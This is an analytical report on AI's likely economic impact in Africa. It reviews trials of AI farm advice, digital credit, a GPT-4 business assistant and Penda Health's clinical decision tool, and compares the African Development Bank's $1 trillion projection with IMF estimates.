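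A smaller Kenyan pilot addresses missing inputs by giving farmers and local agents an AI service that combines advice with help coordinating with each other, according to J-PAL's *LLM-Powered Digital Advisory Services for Agripreneurs and Smallholders*. The full trial planned afterwards will include a third group that gets advice alone. If advice alone does little, the initiative's sponsors would need to finance input supply or credit along with the phone service. They plan to reach twenty countries by the end of 2027, so they could still use the first Kenyan results when choosing projects in most of those countries.

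### Credit scores and small loans

A market trader may sell steadily for years and still fail to get a loan because she has no bank records. AI credit scoring uses other information, such as her mobile money payments. Software finds patterns in the records of past borrowers that separate those who repaid from those who did not, then uses these patterns to score new applicants. *Cracking the Credit Code* (Singhal and ElShazly, 2026) reports that Eshandi, a lender in Zambia, automatically approves very small loans for applicants who score above 0.9.

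Singhal and ElShazly mapped 448 credit-scoring firms around the world for the IFC and found that full automation is rare and many firms still combine AI with fixed rules. At Eshandi, women score slightly higher than men and are more likely to get repeat loans. This is encouraging, but it does not show that AI chose borrowers better than a simpler method would have. No African trial appears to have compared the two.

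Lenders also have trouble judging their own scores, because they never learn whether the people they rejected would have repaid. They can find out by approving some of these applicants at random. Two African lenders have done this, which also let researchers measure whether the loans helped.

*Welfare Effects of Digital Credit* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2025) studied people in Nigeria who got a loan only because of a lottery. After three months, these borrowers reported substantially higher well-being than similar applicants without a loan. But the loans had no significant effect on income or spending, and the researchers could rule out a large effect in either direction. Offering people larger loans made no difference. According to Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation, the first loans ranged from $2.75 to $35.75 and the survey covered 1,618 applicants.

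The Kenyan results look better for borrowers. Zawya's *Digital credit improves Kenyans financial health despite shortfalls* reported that the lender Tala approved 5,023 people at random after first rejecting them, and that researchers compared them with 4,352 people whom it turned down completely. The borrowers' average spending per transaction rose by 15% and they travelled to 9.4% more cities, according to The Standard's *Digital loans challenge credit norms, boost income*. The gains were larger when people used the loans for business. However, these measures come from borrowers' phones, and people may spend more simply because they have borrowed money.

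An older study of M-Shwari, a Kenyan mobile loan service, found that digital credit can also work as a kind of insurance. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026), which summarises the study, reports that about 34% of eligible people borrowed, and that the loans made them about six percentage points less likely to go without essentials after losing income. This benefit is different from the rise in productivity that the sponsors promise.

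Small loans may explain why researchers have found so little effect on income. In half of the welfare studies reviewed in Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Promise and Harms of Digital Credit*, the average loan was under $3. A loan that size might buy food in a bad week but would hardly expand a market stall. Larger business loans could do more, though they would also leave a trader deeper in debt if sales were poor.

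All these trials test loans, not the quality of AI scoring. A score is designed to predict who will repay, not who will benefit, so a lender could use AI to halve its losses without making any trader richer. In payment tools, AI is mainly used to spot fraud, and the sponsors cited no figures for what traders would gain from that.

### An AI adviser for small businesses

The closest test of AI's effect on traders themselves is a five-month trial with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs, reported in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*. Otis, Clarke and colleagues gave a randomly chosen group access to a business assistant powered by GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. Gaskell's *Does ChatGPT Really Help Small Businesses?* reports that the entrepreneurs ran businesses such as fast food joints, poultry farms and internet cafés, and reached the assistant through WhatsApp.

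The researchers found no significant effect on average revenue or profit. But the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that the assistant made entrepreneurs who had been doing badly before the trial do nearly 10% worse, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%.

The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they chose to follow different parts of it. The same advice could therefore help one business and hurt another. In a hypothetical case, an assistant suggests both cutting prices and advertising more. An experienced owner may know that her margins are too thin for a price cut and only advertise, while a struggling one cuts prices and loses money on every sale.

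GPT-4 is now several generations old, and a current model would probably give better advice and might prompt users for their costs before suggesting a discount. But the harm came from entrepreneurs' choices among the suggestions, so a better model may not remove it completely. A programme for market traders should therefore report results separately for the weakest businesses. Otherwise, if half of its users lost 10% and the other half gained 15%, the average would be a gain of 2.5%, which the sponsors could truthfully report as a success.

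### Decision support in Nairobi's clinics

Clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's internship, provide much of Kenya's primary care. Penda Health, a private network of clinics in Nairobi, gives its clinical officers a tool called AI Consult. Each time an officer finishes part of a patient's record, the software sends the notes and a summary of the relevant treatment guidelines to a language model. The officer then sees a green mark if there is no concern, a yellow one for optional advice or a red warning for a serious problem. The officer must read a red warning before continuing but can overrule it.

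Two large studies have compared officers who had the tool with officers who did not. OpenAI, which makes the model, paid for the first study and helped to write it up in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025). *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a stricter trial, run soon afterwards by a team led from a Kenyan medical research institute. Penda staff took part in both studies.

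| | First study (Korom and colleagues) | Follow-up trial (Agweyu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | January to April 2025 | April to July 2025 |
| Size | 39,849 visits, 106 clinicians, 15 clinics | 9,691 patients, 103 clinicians, 16 clinics |
| Who got the AI tool | About half of the clinicians, chosen at random | About half of the clinicians, chosen at random |
| Main measure | Errors that outside physicians found in a sample of 5,666 visits | Treatment failure within 14 days |
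| Main result | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors | No significant difference: 2.2% with AI, 2.0% without |

The error percentages in the first study are relative. They correspond to a fall in treatment errors from roughly 57% of visits to 50%, and in diagnostic errors from about 35% to 29%. The physicians did not know which clinicians had used AI, but when two of them rated the same visit, they agreed on whether there was an error only somewhat more often than by chance. When Penda phoned patients after eight days, 3.8% of the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients did not respond.

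The follow-up trial was designed to test whether patients do better with AI. In the raw figures, treatment failed slightly more often with AI, but the two groups were not spread evenly across the clinics. At one clinic, for example, 329 patients saw officers with AI and 24 saw officers without it. After adjusting for clinics and officers, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that AI led to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. The true effect could be anything from 13 fewer to one more, so a large benefit is unlikely but a small one is possible.

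Officers with AI still kept better records. Experts reviewed 2,000 visits and more often judged the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had used the tool. They also reviewed the advice behind 1,000 red warnings. They rated 92% of it mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases and partly in another 57%. The experts thought most of the officers' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified, so the tool might help patients more if officers used it better.

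The tool can also matter a great deal in a few cases without changing the average much. A clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult helped her catch a possible heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. Such cases are so rare that a trial with 10,000 patients can easily fail to detect their effect on deaths and hospital stays. Agweyu and colleagues estimated that detecting a modest effect on these outcomes would take more than 100,000 patients.

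Running the AI model costs about $0.04 per patient. If the tool prevents five treatment failures per 1,000 patients, the model costs $8 for each failure prevented. Spending on antibiotics also fell by about $0.15 per patient, which more than covers the model but may not cover the computers, software development and training.

Both studies used GPT-4o, and OpenAI has since released much stronger models. The bigger uncertainty is whether the results would apply elsewhere. Penda has had digital records since 2017, and an earlier tool without AI had helped raise its compliance with national guidelines from 40% to over 90%. A rural public clinic probably makes more mistakes that AI could catch, but it may lack the computers to run the tool, or the tests and medicines the tool recommends.

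### Quality and maintenance in factories

A quality-control system usually photographs each product on the production line, and a model trained on pictures of good and faulty items flags likely defects. A maintenance system uses sensors to record vibration, temperature and similar measurements. It alerts staff when its model detects patterns that came before past breakdowns, so they can repair the machine before it fails. A factory with only a few breakdowns a year may have too little data to train such a model well.

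The sponsors did not cite a measured result from any African factory, so the following figures are invented. Suppose a bottling plant loses 200 hours a year to breakdowns and each hour costs $500, for a total of $100,000. A maintenance system costs $15,000 a year and warns of half the breakdowns. If staff act in time on half the warnings, the plant saves $25,000, or $10,000 after paying for the system. If they act on only a quarter, it saves $12,500, which is $2,500 less than the system costs.

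The closest comparable evidence comes from Penda's clinics, where staff also had to decide whether to act on automatic warnings, though the comparison is loose because a machine is much simpler than a patient. In the first month, officers with AI left a red warning unresolved at the end of a visit almost as often as officers who could not see the warnings. After Penda sped up the software and coached the officers, the share of visits with AI that ended this way fell from 35–40% to 20%.

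Factories could also run the AI in the background without showing staff its warnings, as Penda did. After six months, a plant could count how many breakdowns the system predicted and how many of its warnings were false. The sponsors could require this test before financing a full installation.

### Why the effects of a pilot may shrink

Pilots usually get more attention than the services that follow them. Korom and colleagues found a 4.3% reduction in treatment errors during Penda's first month with the tool, which was not statistically significant. The reduction reached 12.7% after managers began coaching officers one to one, showing them how they compared with their colleagues, and publicly praising those who used the tool well. If 57% of visits would involve a treatment error without the tool, it would prevent about 7,200 errors per 100,000 visits with this support, and about 2,500 at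 the first month's rate. Some of the improvement may have come from faster software or practice, but a health ministry that bought the software without the coaching should still expect a smaller effect.

Some technical problems appear only when many people use a service at once. AI Consult slowed down badly after Penda extended it to half of its clinicians, because the software was sending so many requests at the same time. Engineers had to rebuild part of it before clinicians could get advice quickly enough to use it.

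The first users of a service tend to be easier to help. The farmers who tried the AI advisers in Kenya and Bihar were unusually well educated, and less educated users had more trouble understanding the advice. Extending such a service to remote villages will also add languages that the software handles less well.

Small pilots can also exaggerate effects for statistical reasons. A small trial can detect only a large effect, so the trials that report success have often overestimated the effect by chance. Surveys can exaggerate effects too. Fabregas and colleagues found larger effects on lime use when they asked farmers what they had used than when they checked purchase records. In one of the projects, some farmers reported buying lime from shops that had not stocked it.

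A service can benefit each user less as more people use it. If an advice service helps a few hundred farmers in a pilot grow more maize, they can sell the extra at the usual price, but if it later helps a million, the price may fall. Consumers would benefit from cheaper food, but farmers' incomes would rise by less than the pilot suggested.

Some services, especially simple ones, remain effective at large scale. Fabregas and colleagues found similar effects across six text programmes run by three organisations, some of them very large. The cost per user can also fall as a service grows, because a library of farming advice costs about the same to build for a thousand farmers as for a million.

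The sponsors could measure these changes as the initiative expands. A ministry that cannot reach every district in the first year could choose the first districts by lottery and compare their harvests or clinic records with those of districts still waiting. The comparison would cost little beyond collecting the data, but the ministry would have to plan it before the service starts.

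## How the Bank's report arrives at one trillion dollars

The sponsors' $1 trillion figure comes from the June 2025 report and covers whole economies, whereas the trials measured what single services did for a few thousand people at a time. The $1 trillion is 4% of a $25 trillion worldwide gain from AI. The Bank has not given a source for either the 4% or the $25 trillion in its announcements, and the 4% looks high compared with other estimates. The initiative would pay for only a small part of what the projection assumes.

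### One trillion dollars as a share of output

Bazara Tech expects Africa's GDP to reach $4.23 trillion in 2035 if the continent stays on its current path, with steady improvements in infrastructure, trade and services. If Africa also creates the right conditions for AI, Bazara Tech expects GDP to reach $5.23 trillion, which is $1 trillion, or about 24%, higher.

In December 2025, the African Development Bank described the same sum as "nearly one-third" of the continent's current output. Both figures can be right. One trillion dollars is nearly a third of just over $3 trillion, roughly the size of Africa's economy today. By 2035 the economy should be larger even without an AI push, so the same sum would be a smaller share of it. The 24% is the better measure of AI's effect because it compares output in 2035 with and without that push.

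If Africa's output was $3.1 trillion in 2025, the report's projections imply growth of about 3.2% a year without AI and about 5.4% with it. AI would account for nearly half of the continent's growth over the decade.

These growth rates assume that Bazara Tech adjusted its figures for inflation. The Bank did not specify this in its announcement, but the company probably made the adjustment. Otherwise, with inflation of 2% a year, $4.23 trillion in 2035 would buy only what $3.5 trillion buys now, and real growth would be about 1% a year, slower than Africa's population is growing.

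### The five sectors

Bazara Tech assigned more than half of the gain to five sectors.

| Sector | Share of the gain | Extra output in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 20% | $200 billion |
| Wholesale and retail | 14% | $140 billion |
| Manufacturing | 9% | $90 billion |
| Finance | 8% | $80 billion |
| Health | 7% | $70 billion |
| The five together | 58% | $580 billion |
| The rest of the economy | 42% | $420 billion |

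This is the 58% that the sponsors quoted in October. The four uses they listed all belong to these sectors, and payment and credit tools for traders fall under both retail and finance. The other $420 billion would have to come from industries such as mining, transport and construction, for which the sponsors gave no examples.

Bazara Tech probably started with the total and divided it among the sectors, in which case the sector figures don't independently support the total. If it had estimated the gains for farms, shops and factories separately and added them up, the sum would be very unlikely to equal exactly 4% of $25 trillion.

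If farming makes up a sixth of Africa's GDP in 2035, it would produce about $705 billion without the AI push. The extra $200 billion expected from agriculture would therefore raise its output by 28%. The farming trials so far give little reason to expect that much from advice. Precision farming, irrigation and models of climate risk, which African Leadership Magazine's *AI and Africa* also mentions, could provide part of the increase, but they usually need equipment that small farmers cannot afford.

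Statistics offices usually value a public clinic's work at what the clinic costs to run, so a better diagnosis adds nothing directly to GDP. Private clinics could earn more, and healthier people could work more, but much of that extra work would be counted in the output of farms and factories. AI could therefore do a lot of good in public clinics without producing anything like $70 billion of measured health output.

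### Three scenarios and one global total

Bazara Tech describes three possible futures. Tech in Africa's *AfDB Report* calls the middle one "Fragmented Progress" but gives no GDP figure for it, and neither does WATHI's longer summary.

| Scenario | What happens | Africa's share of the global gain | Extra African GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status Quo Drift | Pilot projects multiply but stay small | About 1% | About $250 billion |
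| Fragmented Progress | Some countries and industries advance while others fall behind | Not found | Not found |
| Full Flywheel Activation | Shared computing becomes affordable and tools spread across the continent | 4% | $1 trillion |

If $250 billion is 1% of the worldwide gain, that gain is $25 trillion, and $1 trillion is 4% of the same amount. Bazara Tech therefore held the worldwide gain fixed and changed only Africa's share. If the middle scenario works the same way, a 2% share would be worth $500 billion and a 3% share would be worth $750 billion.

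African Leadership Magazine also reports an estimate of more than $25 trillion by 2035 and an African share of about 4%, but does not name the source, which would most naturally appear in the report's annexes. Without the source, outsiders cannot check what the $25 trillion includes or whether Bazara Tech calculated the 4% or assumed it.

The lowest scenario, Status Quo Drift, also makes it unclear what the $1 trillion is added to. Both this scenario and Bazara Tech's $4.23 trillion baseline describe Africa on its current path, but the scenario includes a $250 billion gain from AI. If that gain is on top of the baseline, Africa would reach $4.48 trillion without any special effort, and the full programme would add $750 billion to that, or about 17%. If the baseline already includes the gain, the scenarios and the headline figure start from different points.

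### Why Africa's share matters most

A simple way to estimate Africa's gain from AI is to assume that its share of the global gain equals its share of the world economy. Eyeni Kakindé (2025) did this for the Banque de France in *Essor de l’intelligence artificielle en Afrique*. He multiplied a 2017 estimate by the consultancy PwC, that AI could add $15.7 trillion to the world economy in 2030, by Africa's share of world GDP, about 2.5%. The result was $397 billion, or 14% of Africa's GDP in 2024.

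The two methods differ only in the numbers they use, so it is easy to see how each number affects the result.

| Africa's share | If the global gain is $15.7 trillion | If the global gain is $25 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $157 billion | $250 billion |
| 2.5% | $393 billion | $625 billion |
| 4% | $628 billion | $1 trillion |

The larger global total may be reasonable, because PwC made its estimate years before the current generation of language models and the Bank's projection is for a date five years later. The 4% is harder to defend, because it means that AI would raise Africa's output by a percentage about 1.6 times as large as the world's.

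PwC's newer research implies a smaller gain for Africa than even the Bank's lowest scenario. PwC's *AI could boost global GDP by up to 15 percentage points* (2025) gives that figure for the decade to 2035, but the gain for Africa is only up to 4.9 points, as IT-Online reported. If AI raises Africa's output by a third as much as the world's in percentage terms, and Africa has 2.5% of the world economy, its share of the global gain is about 0.8%. PwC's best case for Africa would be worth roughly $150 billion to $210 billion, depending on whether the 4.9 points refer to today's output or that of 2035.

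At the opening of the AI Hub in June 2025, the month of the Bank's report, Neto of UNDP, one of the initiative's sponsors, said that only 10% of AI's global benefit would reach the Global South, excluding China. To get 4% of the total, Africa would need two-fifths of that 10%, leaving the rest for India, Brazil, Indonesia and the other developing countries. India's economy alone is larger than Africa's. Inter Press Service's *Africa Can Grow Faster With AI* (2026) reports that IMF researchers expect AI to add 0.2% to Sub-Saharan Africa's GDP at current levels of preparedness.

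Eyeni Kakindé argues that AI could help Africa catch up, as mobile banking did, by making up for the shortage of trained specialists. This supports a large African share, since a tool that gives basic medical or farming advice is more useful where there is no doctor or adviser nearby. But the same shortages make the tools harder to introduce, and Africa scores less than half as much as the G20 on the report's own readiness index. A share well above Africa's economic weight therefore needs a better argument than the Bank has published so far.

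### The five conditions

Bazara Tech's $1 trillion estimate depends on progress in data, computing, skills, trust and capital. Good data, affordable computing and skilled people make useful tools possible. Clear rules on privacy and safety give the public a reason to trust the tools, and capital from investors helps the successful ones grow. More users then bring in more money and data, which developers can use to improve the tools.

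The report contains a goal for each condition by 2030.

| Condition | Goal for 2030 |
|---|---|
| Data | 60 national and regional catalogues of data that others can find and reuse |
| Computing | Four shared "data embassies" in full operation |
| Skills | 30,000 mid-career machine-learning engineers |
| Trust | AI laws that allow audits, and public registers of algorithms, in 20 countries |
| Capital | $5 billion for growing companies in the five main sectors |

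An example shows why Bazara Tech wants the five conditions to improve together. Suppose a service works only for people who have all five, and 80% of potential users have each one. If the gaps fall at random, about 33% have all five. Raising one condition to 100% would increase this to 41%. In reality, the same poor districts tend to lack several conditions at once, so the share would be higher, but spending on a single condition would still achieve less than its planners expected.

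A single telephone service for farmers can start even if some of the five conditions are missing. But raising a continent's output by 24% would need thousands of services in many industries, and each missing condition would stop some of them.

The $1 trillion is therefore a maximum, taken from the scenario in which all five conditions improve across Africa. The African Development Bank gives no probability for that scenario in the excerpts that WATHI published. The sponsors usually say "up to" when they quote the figure, but readers can easily mistake it for a forecast.

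### The three phases

Most of the gain comes late in the report's timetable. From 2025 to 2027, governments and companies are meant to run pilots, write policies and install the first computing capacity. From 2028 to 2031, they would link infrastructure across borders and expand training and investment. AI would spread through all regions and industries only from 2032 to 2035.

The Bank also expected a slow start in its November 2026 economic outlook. *Intelligence artificielle* (Camara, 2026) reports that the Bank repeated the $1 trillion projection for 2035 but expected Africa to gain little from the AI boom in the short to medium term, because African economies take part mainly as suppliers of raw materials.

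The two statements are compatible only if growth speeds up sharply after 2030. If AI adds almost nothing before then and the economy grows at its baseline rate, output must grow by about 7.6% a year from 2030 to 2035 to reach $5.23 trillion. A few African countries have grown that fast for several years, but the whole continent would have to do it at once. Software can spread quickly once it works, as mobile money did in Kenya, but farms and factories take longer to change because they may need new machines, suppliers or skills before the software is useful.

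Bazara Tech also expected the share of small businesses and public services using AI to rise by 30 percentage points between 2028 and 2032. As a rough check, if adoption rose by 30 points throughout the economy and the new users were of average size, each would have to produce about 79% more to raise total output by 24%. If adoption rose by 60 points by 2035, the required gain would be about 39%. Large companies could account for some of the increase, but the Kenyan entrepreneurs who received an AI business assistant had no significant average gain in revenue or profit.

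### From the projection to the initiative

The initiative's $10 billion is all the investment its sponsors hope for over ten years, while the $1 trillion is extra output in one year, 2035. Output also differs from an investor's return because it includes workers' wages and the taxes that governments collect. The two figures therefore don't show that each dollar invested would bring in a hundred.

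The gap is wider over the whole decade. If the gain from AI rose evenly from $100 billion in 2026 to $1 trillion in 2035, the extra output would total $5.5 trillion, or $550 for every dollar invested. The report also predicts $150 billion a year in additional tax revenue, as Balogun notes. That would be enough to repay the entire $10 billion in about 24 days. The need for a roadshow to persuade finance ministries suggests that the initiative could not produce such a return on its own.

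A more realistic calculation starts with the $10 billion investment. If each dollar raised yearly output by one dollar, an exceptionally good result for a development project, Africa's GDP would rise by $10 billion a year, or 1% of the projected gain. For the investment to produce even a tenth of that gain, each dollar would have to add $10 to output every year.

Some of the money would also come too late, because a project financed in 2034 may not have many users by the end of 2035.

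The projection assumes far more spending than the initiative would bring. Eyeni Kakindé reports that closing Africa's energy gap would take $190 billion a year from 2026 to 2030, about 190 times the initiative's yearly target. AI needs only part of that energy, but the businesses meant to use AI need much of the rest. Bazara Tech also expected private companies to spend at least 1% of GDP a year on AI in the countries it called Scale Accelerators. If those countries produced a quarter of Africa's output, this spending would exceed $10 billion a year by 2035, as much as the initiative hopes to raise in a decade.

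The initiative's headline sum resembles only one item in the June 2025 plan. Tech in Africa lists $10 billion in mixed public and private finance among the plan's requirements, along with AI rules in at least 20 countries, six data embassies and 60 open data platforms. Money from the initiative could help with the other items, but governments would still have to pass the laws and share the data.

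UNDP partly recognised this in its October release by using the phrase "can contribute to". The February launch text had described the initiative as "unlocking" the $1 trillion, according to Onyeagoro. The wording is more careful still in the Bank's French version, carried by allAfrica, which links the initiative's money only to jobs and presents the $1 trillion separately as the report's estimate of what AI could do.

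"Contribute to" can reasonably mean that the initiative would cause some of the gain. It cannot mean that $10 billion would produce $1 trillion, or that Africa would lose the $1 trillion without the initiative. The phrase sets no minimum, so a single successful project would make the claim true.

The sponsors could argue that their effect will be larger than one would expect from their spending. For example, a digital identity system might allow hundreds of private companies to offer loans and insurance, and other countries might copy a farming service that succeeds in one. Such effects do occur, but they are hard to credit to any one party, because the companies and the other governments would also have contributed.

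The initiative could be worthwhile even if it added far less than $1 trillion to African output. If its projects raised output by $5 billion a year, that would be only 0.5% of the projection, but still an excellent result for $10 billion of investment.

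## Why the IMF expects a much smaller gain

Researchers at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimate that AI will add 0.4% to sub-Saharan Africa's GDP over ten years if conditions stay as they are, and about 4% if countries adopt it quickly. The African Development Bank's 24% is six times the higher figure. Most of the gap comes from the Bank's assumption that AI will add much more to the world economy than the IMF researchers assume, and the rest from its assumption that Africa will gain more than other regions.

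The IMF estimates come from a July 2026 paper by Schindler and colleagues, which is staff research and not an official IMF forecast. *Unlocking the Potential* describes the lower estimate as a diagnosis of what today's power supply, internet access and skills allow. The Bank still kept to its own $1 trillion projection in November, Camara reported.

### How the estimate works

The economist Daron Acemoglu used this method in 2024 to estimate AI's effect on the United States. It starts from the tasks that make up people's jobs and needs three numbers for each sector of the economy:

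- **Exposure** is the share of tasks that AI could take over or assist with.
- **Adoption** is the share of workers or firms that use AI.
- **Saving** is the proportion by which AI cuts the cost of a task.

Multiplying the three gives the gain in one sector. The researchers then weight each sector by its size and add up the results:

Productivity gain over ten years = sum over all sectors of (gross output ÷ GDP) × exposure × adoption × saving

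Productivity here means total factor productivity, or output per combined unit of labour and capital. The weights add up to more than one because gross output includes goods that other firms use as inputs. When a mill sells flour to a bakery, the flour counts in the output of both. If AI makes milling cheaper, bread also becomes cheaper to produce, and the larger weights account for this.

Schindler and colleagues set values for each sector but did not publish them in a table. Their text and charts contain these broader figures for the region.

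| Parameter | Value for sub-Saharan Africa | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | About 22% of jobs | An index that compares AI's abilities with those each occupation requires |
| Adoption | About 9% | Microsoft data on AI use on Windows computers, adjusted for phone use |
| Saving | About 30% in most sectors, and about a third of that in farming | Values common in earlier research |

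A rough calculation can treat the whole economy as one sector with a weight of one. AI would then affect only about 2% of the region's work (22% × 9%), and a 30% saving on that work would raise productivity by 0.6%.

The published estimate is 0.2%, probably in part because the 30% applies only to labour costs, which the paper's GDP figures imply are about half of all costs. That would reduce the result to 0.3%. The smaller savings in farming would reduce it further, although the sector weights would raise it. Outsiders cannot reproduce the 0.2% exactly without the sector values, but any reasonable version of the calculation gives a small number.

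The same method gives a productivity gain of about 1% in Europe and the Americas. About 55% of jobs there are exposed to AI, and adoption is two to three times as high as in sub-Saharan Africa. The differences in exposure and adoption alone would make the gain about six times as large as in sub-Saharan Africa, which is close to the estimated five times. Within sub-Saharan Africa, the estimates range from almost nothing in several countries to about 0.4% in South Africa.

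### The effect on GDP under current conditions

The paper puts the effect on GDP at 0.4%, with 0.2% from higher productivity and 0.2% from the investment that follows. Press accounts often give the effect as 0.2%.

The researchers assume that companies add machines and buildings in proportion to the growth in output. If half of all income goes to the owners of capital, a 0.2% rise in productivity first raises output by 0.2%. Expanding capital by the same percentage adds another 0.1%, which justifies more investment worth 0.05%, and so on until the total reaches 0.4%. As a formula:

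GDP gain = productivity gain ÷ (1 − capital's share of income)

Some of the confusion comes from the researchers. Three of them wrote in an Inter Press Service article that AI would add just 0.2% to the region's GDP under current conditions. Schindler also told a reporter that many countries might see productivity and growth gains of just 0.2%, which he called "a rounding error", according to Reuters' *AI could lift Sub-Saharan Africa economy 4% if power, internet improve* (2026).

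Faster adoption would raise GDP by ten times as much as the current trajectory, 4.0% compared with 0.4%. *IMF: Faster AI Adoption Could Lift Africa's GDP by 4%* (Whitehead, 2026) puts the ratio at twenty because it compares a GDP figure with a productivity figure, which makes the benefit of faster adoption look twice as large as it is. Even so, Schindler is right that the 0.4% gain is tiny. In a country with an average income of $1,000, it would be worth $4 per person after ten years.

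### What makes the higher estimate ten times as large

Schindler and colleagues reach the higher estimate by relaxing three assumptions and then adding the extra investment.

| Step | Percentage points added | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Current conditions | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| AI affects more sectors | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Faster adoption | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Larger gains in farming | 0.8 | 2.1 (total productivity gain) |
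| Extra investment | 1.9 | 4.0 (total GDP gain) |

The low estimate assumes no adoption in sectors with little exposure, so the second step mostly adds adoption in those sectors. In the third step, the researchers assume that Africans come to use AI as much as people in richer regions do. One chart in the paper labels 30% as high adoption and 16% as low, but the text suggests that the result may rest on a rate of about 40%. In a related analysis, AI spreads slowly if it follows the path of electricity in Africa, and quickly if it follows the average path of mobile phones and the internet.

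The farming step is the hardest to support. Farming counts as a low-exposure sector because most of the work is physical, but Schindler and colleagues argue that AI can raise harvests by improving farmers' decisions about planting, pests and fertiliser. If farming is a sixth of the economy, farm productivity would have to rise by about 4.8% to add 0.8% to total productivity. If 30% of farmers used AI, those farmers would have to become about 16% more productive.

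One of the studies they cite found almost exactly that. Farmers who used NDEMRI, an AI text-message service, had yields 16.6% higher and farm incomes 23% higher than a matched group over one season. However, matching gives weaker evidence than choosing users by lottery, because farmers who sign up may be more ambitious than similar-looking neighbours. In the large trials of ordinary text messages in Kenya and Rwanda, only about two farmers in a hundred changed what they did as a result. Nearly a third of the region's farmers would therefore have to match one of the best results so far.

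Even the full 4% would add only about 0.4 percentage points a year to growth over ten years. The World Bank expects growth of 4.3% in 2026, according to Polity's *World Bank raises Africa's 2026 growth forecast, urges AI investments* (2026), so a country growing at that rate would grow at about 4.7%. The researchers stress that the higher estimate depends on governments improving electricity, internet access and skills.

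### Investment, learning and prices

Almost half of the 4% comes from investment rather than from AI's direct effect on productivity. The formula implies that the region's stock of machines, buildings and other capital must grow by an extra 4%. If that stock is worth twice the region's yearly output of roughly $2 trillion, the extra capital would cost about $160 billion, or 16 times the initiative's ten-year fundraising goal. Most of that money would have to come from companies investing because AI had made them more productive.

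The researchers describe three other ways AI could raise growth but do not include them in the 4%. AI could help people learn faster, create new kinds of work, and speed up scientific research. Faster research could raise growth permanently, whereas a cost saving raises output only once.

The evidence on learning is promising. Schindler and colleagues cite a six-week programme in Nigerian secondary schools, in which pupils tutored with a chatbot learned as much as they normally would in about two years. If that result held across the region, the benefit would be large, but most of it would come after the ten years the estimate covers, because a pupil who is 13 today will still be at the start of a career in 2036.

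Price changes could work in the opposite direction. If AI makes some services much cheaper to produce, their prices fall and they make up a smaller share of the economy. Services with slower productivity growth, such as health care and public administration, then make up a larger share, which holds back average productivity. The researchers estimate that this reduces the gain by around 0.1 percentage points a year and call the effect limited, but over ten years it adds up to about one percentage point, nearly half of the 2.1% gain in the high-adoption case.

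### Comparing the estimates

The estimates below cover different areas and use different methods. The Bank's rows compare its projected gains with its 2035 baseline of $4.23 trillion.

| Estimate | Area | Gain in GDP over about ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Schindler and colleagues, current conditions | Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.4% |
| Schindler and colleagues, high adoption | Sub-Saharan Africa | 4.0% |
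| PwC, best case | Africa | 4.9 percentage points |
| African Development Bank, lowest scenario | Africa | 5.9% |
| African Development Bank, highest scenario | Africa | 24% |

Even the Bank's lowest scenario, in which pilot projects never grow, has a larger gain than the IMF researchers' most optimistic case. Using the Bank's baseline, a 4% gain would be worth about $170 billion in 2035 and a 0.4% gain about $17 billion, compared with the headline figure of $1 trillion.

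The two estimates cover different regions, but that explains very little of the gap. The Bank's figure covers all 54 African countries, while the IMF paper leaves out North Africa. If sub-Saharan countries produce two-thirds of the continent's output and gain 4%, North Africa would have to gain more than 60% to bring the average up to 24%. Another IMF team, whose results Schindler and colleagues summarise, studied a group of countries that includes North Africa. In its more optimistic scenario, productivity there rises by only 0.3% to 2.2% over ten years.

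The baselines also differ, but not enough to matter much. The IMF researchers compare output with and without AI, whereas the Bank's baseline may already include some gain from AI. One way around this is to compare each side's best case with its own weak-adoption case. The IMF researchers' high-adoption case puts GDP 3.6% above their current-conditions case. The Bank's equivalent is about 17%, or the full 24% if its baseline already includes the gain in its lowest scenario.

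The IMF's estimate for Africa is smaller mainly because its estimate for the whole world is smaller. The Bank's figures imply that AI will raise world output by about 15% by 2035, and Africa's by 1.6 times that percentage. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025) estimated that AI would raise world GDP by 1.3% to nearly 4% over ten years. The paper calculated each country's productivity gain from its exposure to AI, preparedness for it, and access to chips and data, then used these gains in an IMF model of the world economy.

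In the higher estimates from the two IMF studies, AI adds about 4% to output both worldwide and in sub-Saharan Africa. The Bank's estimate of the world gain is nearly four times as large, and its assumption that Africa will gain 1.6 times as much as the world accounts for the rest of the sixfold gap. This split is rough because the two IMF studies use different models.

Cerutti and colleagues give less reason to think that Africa will do better than average. They found that advanced economies could gain up to twice as much as low-income countries. If poorer countries had limited access to AI technology, the gain in the United States would be more than three times theirs. Better preparation would reduce the difference but not eliminate it.

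PwC's research also projects a much smaller gain for Africa, although its projected gain for the world is as large as the Bank's. A reader can therefore accept the Bank's optimism about AI in general and still doubt that Africa will gain 24%.

The IMF method's high-adoption estimate would have to be six times as large to match the Bank's figure. That would happen, for example, if AI saved twice as much on each task and affected twice as many tasks, and adoption rose by half. The first two changes depend mainly on how good AI becomes.

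### Why the IMF figure may be too low

Schindler and colleagues concede that some of their inputs may be out of date. They assume that AI cuts the cost of a task by about 30%, but mention newer studies that found gains of almost 60% for programmers. None of the three steps towards their higher estimate appears to raise the saving outside farming. Doubling the saving everywhere would increase the GDP gain in the high-adoption case from 4% to about 8%.

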